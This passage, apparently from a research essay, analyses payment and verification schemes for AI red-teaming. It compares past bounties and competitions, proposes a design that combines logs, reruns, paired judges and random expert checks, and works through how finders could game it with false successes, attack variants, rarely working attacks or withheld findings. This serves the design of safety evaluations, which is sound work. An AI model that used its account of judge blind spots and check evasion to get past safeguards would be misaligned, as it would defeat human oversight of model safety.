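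This reply is weaker for rules against "demeaning" or "threatening" language, because judges still have to interpret those words. The policy could define them by how the people affected see the model's output. For example, it could count an output as threatening if at least 30% of the members of any listed group see it that way. The organiser would then have to survey enough people from each group. If 40% of a group sees an output as threatening, a sample of ten people has a 17% chance of falling below the 30% mark, while a sample of 50 has a chance of about 5%. The people surveyed should get the same pay whatever they answer, since the organiser has no correct answer to compare their opinions with.

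## Which payment schemes carry over to red teaming

A red teamer produces her own items and can tailor them to the person or program that will judge them, whereas crowdsourcing researchers usually assume that the organiser chooses the items and the workers only label them. This difference changes which remedies are useful. The table compares the earlier cases by what organisers paid for, who judged the claims, what a finder lost when a claim failed, and how people gamed the scheme.

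| Case | Paid for | Judge | Cost of a failed claim | What people gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd red team, 2022 | Sets of conversations, or hours | The finder | Nothing | Volume, with fill-in templates |
| Beat the Machine, 2011 | Confirmed errors | Freelancers or interns | Seconds of work | Random web addresses claimed as errors |
| Adversarial NLI, 2019 | Confirmed errors | Other crowdworkers | The bonus | Possibly ambiguous statements |
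| DEF CON, 2024 | Patterns of failure and, briefly, single prompts | The vendor's panel | Time | One-off jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, 2024 | Questions passed | A language model | One of two tries | The marking scheme |
| Gray Swan's agent competition, 2025 | Number and speed of successes | Programs and language models | Time | Successes in letter only |
| Novelty experiments, 2025 | Harm score, for some multiplied by novelty | A moderation program | Nothing | Little that anyone detected |
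| curl's bug bounty, 2019–2026 | First report of a real flaw | Maintainers | Time and some reputation | Unchecked guesses |

A finder who made a false claim never lost more than some time, a bonus, or a reputation that she could replace by opening a new account.

### Finders work alone, but judges can overlap

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a work on using AI in economic theory, points out that peer prediction works only if the people it compares have made related observations. Otherwise, a constant answer pays at least as well as an honest one. Usually only one red teamer has seen the output behind a finding, so the organiser has no second report to compare with hers.

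The organiser could give several finders the same target and pay them more when their results agree, but this would pay least for the most useful finding, which is one that nobody else has made. Bounties for the first reporter reward new findings but pay nothing to a second finder who confirms the fault.

Latent-truth models don't suit finders either, because every submission amounts to the same verdict, "success", and a judge who always gives the same answer provides no information to these models. An organiser can still track how many of each finder's reports are real, but it needs another way to establish which ones are.

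Several judges can read the same transcript, so both methods can apply to judges. But finders make the methods harder to use than in ordinary labelling. With unlimited tries, finders can search for blind spots that the judges share, and neither method works against those. They can also submit many bad transcripts, which makes real violations a smaller share of submissions and lowers careful judges' pay under peer prediction.

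Random checks suit both finders and judges because they don't depend on a second opinion from the crowd. They also discourage repeated tries, since each submission carries the same risk of a check. But the organiser has to pay for the trusted checks, and they work only if there is a correct answer for the expert to find.

In red teaming, it can be hard to establish whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* compared eight automated judges on 1,040 outputs. The judges all rejected 918, all accepted 10, and disagreed on the other 112. A single human annotator, who might also be wrong, counted 48 outputs as successes, and the judges disagreed on 39 of those. Some judges counted any reply that complied with the request, while others assessed whether the reply could cause harm. The practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had the same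 difficulty with replies such as fictional instructions for a bomb.

A written rule can settle which of these the organiser pays for. But an expert's disagreement with a finder about harm doesn't show that the finder lied. Penalties for misreporting are easier to justify for facts the organiser can check in a log, such as whether the finder typed the forbidden text herself.

### An untested combination

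No published red-teaming exercise appears to have paid people by peer prediction or penalised them for failing random checks. The panel at DEF CON spot-checked reports but did not fine anyone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* considers a heavy penalty for every wrong submission, but its exercise is hypothetical.

The closest scheme is a design by Aurelius, a project on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. According to Aurelius' *Protocol Architecture*, finders submit prompts with the model's replies, and several judges rerun each prompt. *Incentives* explains that judges earn more for agreeing with one another and can lose some of the cryptocurrency they put up as a stake if they fail spot checks or deviate from the consensus. Finders whose submissions fail earn nothing and may lose reputation. Judges also face test cases with known answers,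 according to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The known answers are a sensible precaution, but a judge who notices a danger that the others miss could lose money for reporting it. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the network's general payment rule, which protects against collusion only if honest participants hold most of the stake. The protection also weakens as scores become more subjective. In simulations, honest participants with 60% of the stake had to produce 60% of the useful work to keep their share if scores didn't vary, and 73% if they varied widely. Aurelius has since published a white paper about a different product, which generates training data from simulated environments. It doesn't seem to have released any results from the red-teaming scheme.

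### A design for 1,000 submissions

An organiser could combine the remedies as follows. Suppose that 50 finders send in 20 submissions each and that every accepted submission earns $50.

1. All attacks take place on the organiser's platform. Software compares each submission with the log and reruns the attack ten times, at a cost of $1. It removes 100 submissions because they don't match the log or never work again. Of the remaining 900, 300 contain a real violation.
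2. Two judges from a larger pool read each transcript. They are right 80% of the time, and each verdict costs an average of $5.
3. An expert reads 180 transcripts (20%) chosen at random before the judges start, plus any others on which the two judges disagree. Each takes half an hour and costs $70, close to the hourly rate for the experts in *Render Before Reading*.
4. The organiser holds all bonuses until the end. A finder forfeits hers if the expert finds that she broke a factual rule, for example by supplying the forbidden text in code.

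The judges' $5 is $2 in flat pay plus an average of $3 for agreeing with the expert on the random sample more often than chance predicts. If reading a transcript takes a judge ten minutes, and that time is worth $2 to her, she is better off reading than guessing.

The table compares this design with two simpler ones, assuming that the expert is always right. The costs leave out finders' bonuses.

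| Method | Transcripts the expert reads | Cost of checking | Harmless outputs paid | Real violations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, reruns and one judge | 0 | $5,500 | 120 | 60 |
| Combined design, independent errors | 410 | $38,700 | 19 | 10 |
| Combined design, identical errors | 180 | $22,600 | 96 | 48 |
| Logs, reruns and an expert for everything | 900 | $64,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the judges' errors are independent, the combined design costs about 60% as much as having the expert read everything. The judges disagree on 32% of transcripts, and the expert has to settle each dispute, which limits the saving. An organiser could reduce this cost by using a latent-truth model to weigh the judges' verdicts. Two judges alone don't provide enough information for such a model, but a rotating pool of six provides 15 pairs to compare, and the expert's random sample supplies trusted answers.

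When the judges always make the same mistakes, the design looks cheaper because they never disagree, but it pays for five times as many harmless outputs as it would if their errors were independent. The expert would discover this by checking the random sample of 180 transcripts, where both judges would be wrong about roughly 36 instead of about seven.

### What finders could still get away with

Suppose a finder has discovered a forbidden trick that fools both judges every time. Only the random sample can catch it, with a 20% chance for each submission. If she has six real successes, she stands to earn $300. Adding one false success raises this to $350, but she keeps the money only 80% of the time, so her expected earnings fall to $280 and she does better to leave it out.

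The threat is weaker for someone who has no real successes to lose. If each write-up costs her $3 in time, her best plan is to submit four false successes, for an average profit of about $70. Without the random check, she would make $940 by submitting 20. The design therefore limits this kind of cheating but leaves it profitable, and someone who can register under ten names can make about $700. The organiser could have the expert check every newcomer's first few accepted reports, but that would cost more.

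Security contests have a similar problem with entrants who break the rules by letting AI do the work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes organisers who required written explanations from teams in line for prizes and interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. They also checked how quickly teams solved each challenge, but used unusual timings only to decide which teams to look at more closely. A red-teaming organiser could use suspicious patterns in its logs in the same way.

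Several other kinds of gaming would survive:

- A finder can collect $50 for each minor variant of one attack. Paying for evidence of a whole pattern, as at DEF CON, would be a better defence than more checks.
- Judges can copy the verdicts of a language model that is more accurate than they are.
- An expert may have the same blind spot as the judges, in which case no check reveals the error.
- A finder can submit an attack that rarely works. One that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten reruns, so the organiser should record how often each attack works as well as whether it does.

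None of the checks recovers a finding that someone has decided to withhold. The organiser can search its logs for successes that finders didn't submit, but a finder can avoid leaving a trace by testing her idea on a public version of the model or not testing it at all. In *An Example Safety Case*, the hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price is one an inexperienced attacker might pay. This could bring in some withheld attacks, but it also gives finders a reason to withhold attacks so they can sell them to the developer there later.

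### Who bears the risk

A forfeited $300 is a small sum for an AI company, but it is 25 hours' pay for someone who earns $12 an hour. Experts also make mistakes. In the combined design, about 47% of real successes that earn a bonus go to the expert. If she wrongly finds a broken rule in 2% of those she reads, an honest finder with six successes has about a 5.5% chance of losing all their bonuses. Among 50 such finders, about three would lose theirs. A second expert should therefore confirm each breach before anyone loses earlier bonuses, and finders need a way to appeal.

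Penalties can also discourage honest finders from reporting doubtful cases. Suppose the organiser cancelled a finder's bonuses whenever the expert rejected one of her reports, whatever the reason. A finder with $300 in earlier bonuses comes across an output that each judge and the expert have an even chance of accepting. On average, submitting it would earn her $25 from the new bonus and lose her $90 from the earlier ones. She would probably not report it, even if it pointed to a serious danger that the written policy did not cover. In the combined design, she would lose only the time spent on the report.

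Red teamers often have little power to contest such decisions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) warns that outsourcing leaves workers with fewer protections and less job security. Non-disclosure agreements can stop them from complaining publicly, which would make it harder to discover that an organiser was rejecting valid reports. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds that contract work and limited healthcare benefits make it difficult to keep the work safe.

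Red teaming can be distressing, because red teamers may have to imagine themselves as abusers or terrorists and then read what the model produces. Most companies in the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025) offered no formal psychological support. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is still little research on red teamers' mental health. Gillespie and colleagues say that constant performance targets can keep workers from using support that does exist. Pay that depends entirely on success adds to this pressure, because a finder earns nothing while taking a break from upsetting material.

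### A wage plus a bonus

Paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus, as in the safety case, is a partial solution. The wage pays for unsuccessful searches, so the bonus can be smaller. A smaller bonus reduces the profit from a false claim, and a contractor who cheats could lose her job.

However, the paper's rule of dropping the weakest contractors can give them a stronger reason to fabricate successes than the bonus does. Someone on $12 an hour earns $1,920 in four 40-hour weeks. If one false success would keep her in the job that long, it could be worth far more to her than a $30 bonus. If writing up a false report costs her $3, fabrication would be worth trying even if the judge accepted only one false report in 600. It would be safer to decide whom to drop based on logged effort and expert-checked work than on the number of successes.

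Peer prediction also has a problem when judges lose their contracts for scoring below a cut-off. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the usual formulas assume each extra point is worth the same to the person who earns it. A cut-off breaks that assumption, so honesty may no longer be a judge's best choice. The paper proposes formulas that keep honesty the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

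*An Example Safety Case* also compares ways of handling wrong submissions. A heavy penalty would be the most realistic, because a real attacker who followed false instructions would lose time. The paper instead rate-limits submissions without penalising wrong ones, which makes the finders' task easier and so tends to overstate the risk. This is reasonable for a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but less suitable for a bounty, where the organiser pays for each mistaken success.

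### Success rates and ordinary use

Even if every accepted submission is real, the share of attempts that succeed isn't the model's failure rate in ordinary use. Finders in Gray Swan's 2025 competition succeeded in an average of 12.7% of sessions. If one in 10,000 ordinary conversations came from someone equally skilled and persistent, and all else were equal, such attacks would cause about 13 failures per million conversations. Applying the competition's rate to every conversation would give 127,000. The true rate could be higher than 13 per million because ordinary users also run into faults that no finder had a reason to look for, such as bad medical advice in reply to an innocent question.

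Simply repeating a request makes it much more likely to succeed at least once. An earlier study sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model once each, with no attack technique, and counted 31% as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sent the same model each request 50 times, at a setting that made the replies more random, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used slightly different judges, but most of the increase probably came from the extra tries. A finder paid per success has a strong reason to keep trying, while an ordinary user usually asks once or twice.

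Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the model, how testers attack it, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers represent and how they sample. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. In simulations with AI attackers, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions describing a risk in very general or very specific terms led to more successes than instructions in between.

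A developer needs a random sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Kaur calculates that 299 independent trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Finding much rarer failures by random sampling takes far larger samples, which is one reason to pay people to look for them.

Paid finders are better at showing that a failure is possible and how much work it takes to produce. The safety case uses them this way, recording how many harmful requests each red teamer fulfils in a given time and using the results to estimate how much effort a less skilled attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

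A red team that reports nothing can also be informative, but only if finders would have reported a success. Following Kaur's method, suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If finders report every success, a lack of reports raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. If they withhold half of their successes, the organiser hears of a break only 45% of the time for the unsafe model and 5% for the safe one, so a lack of reports raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.7.
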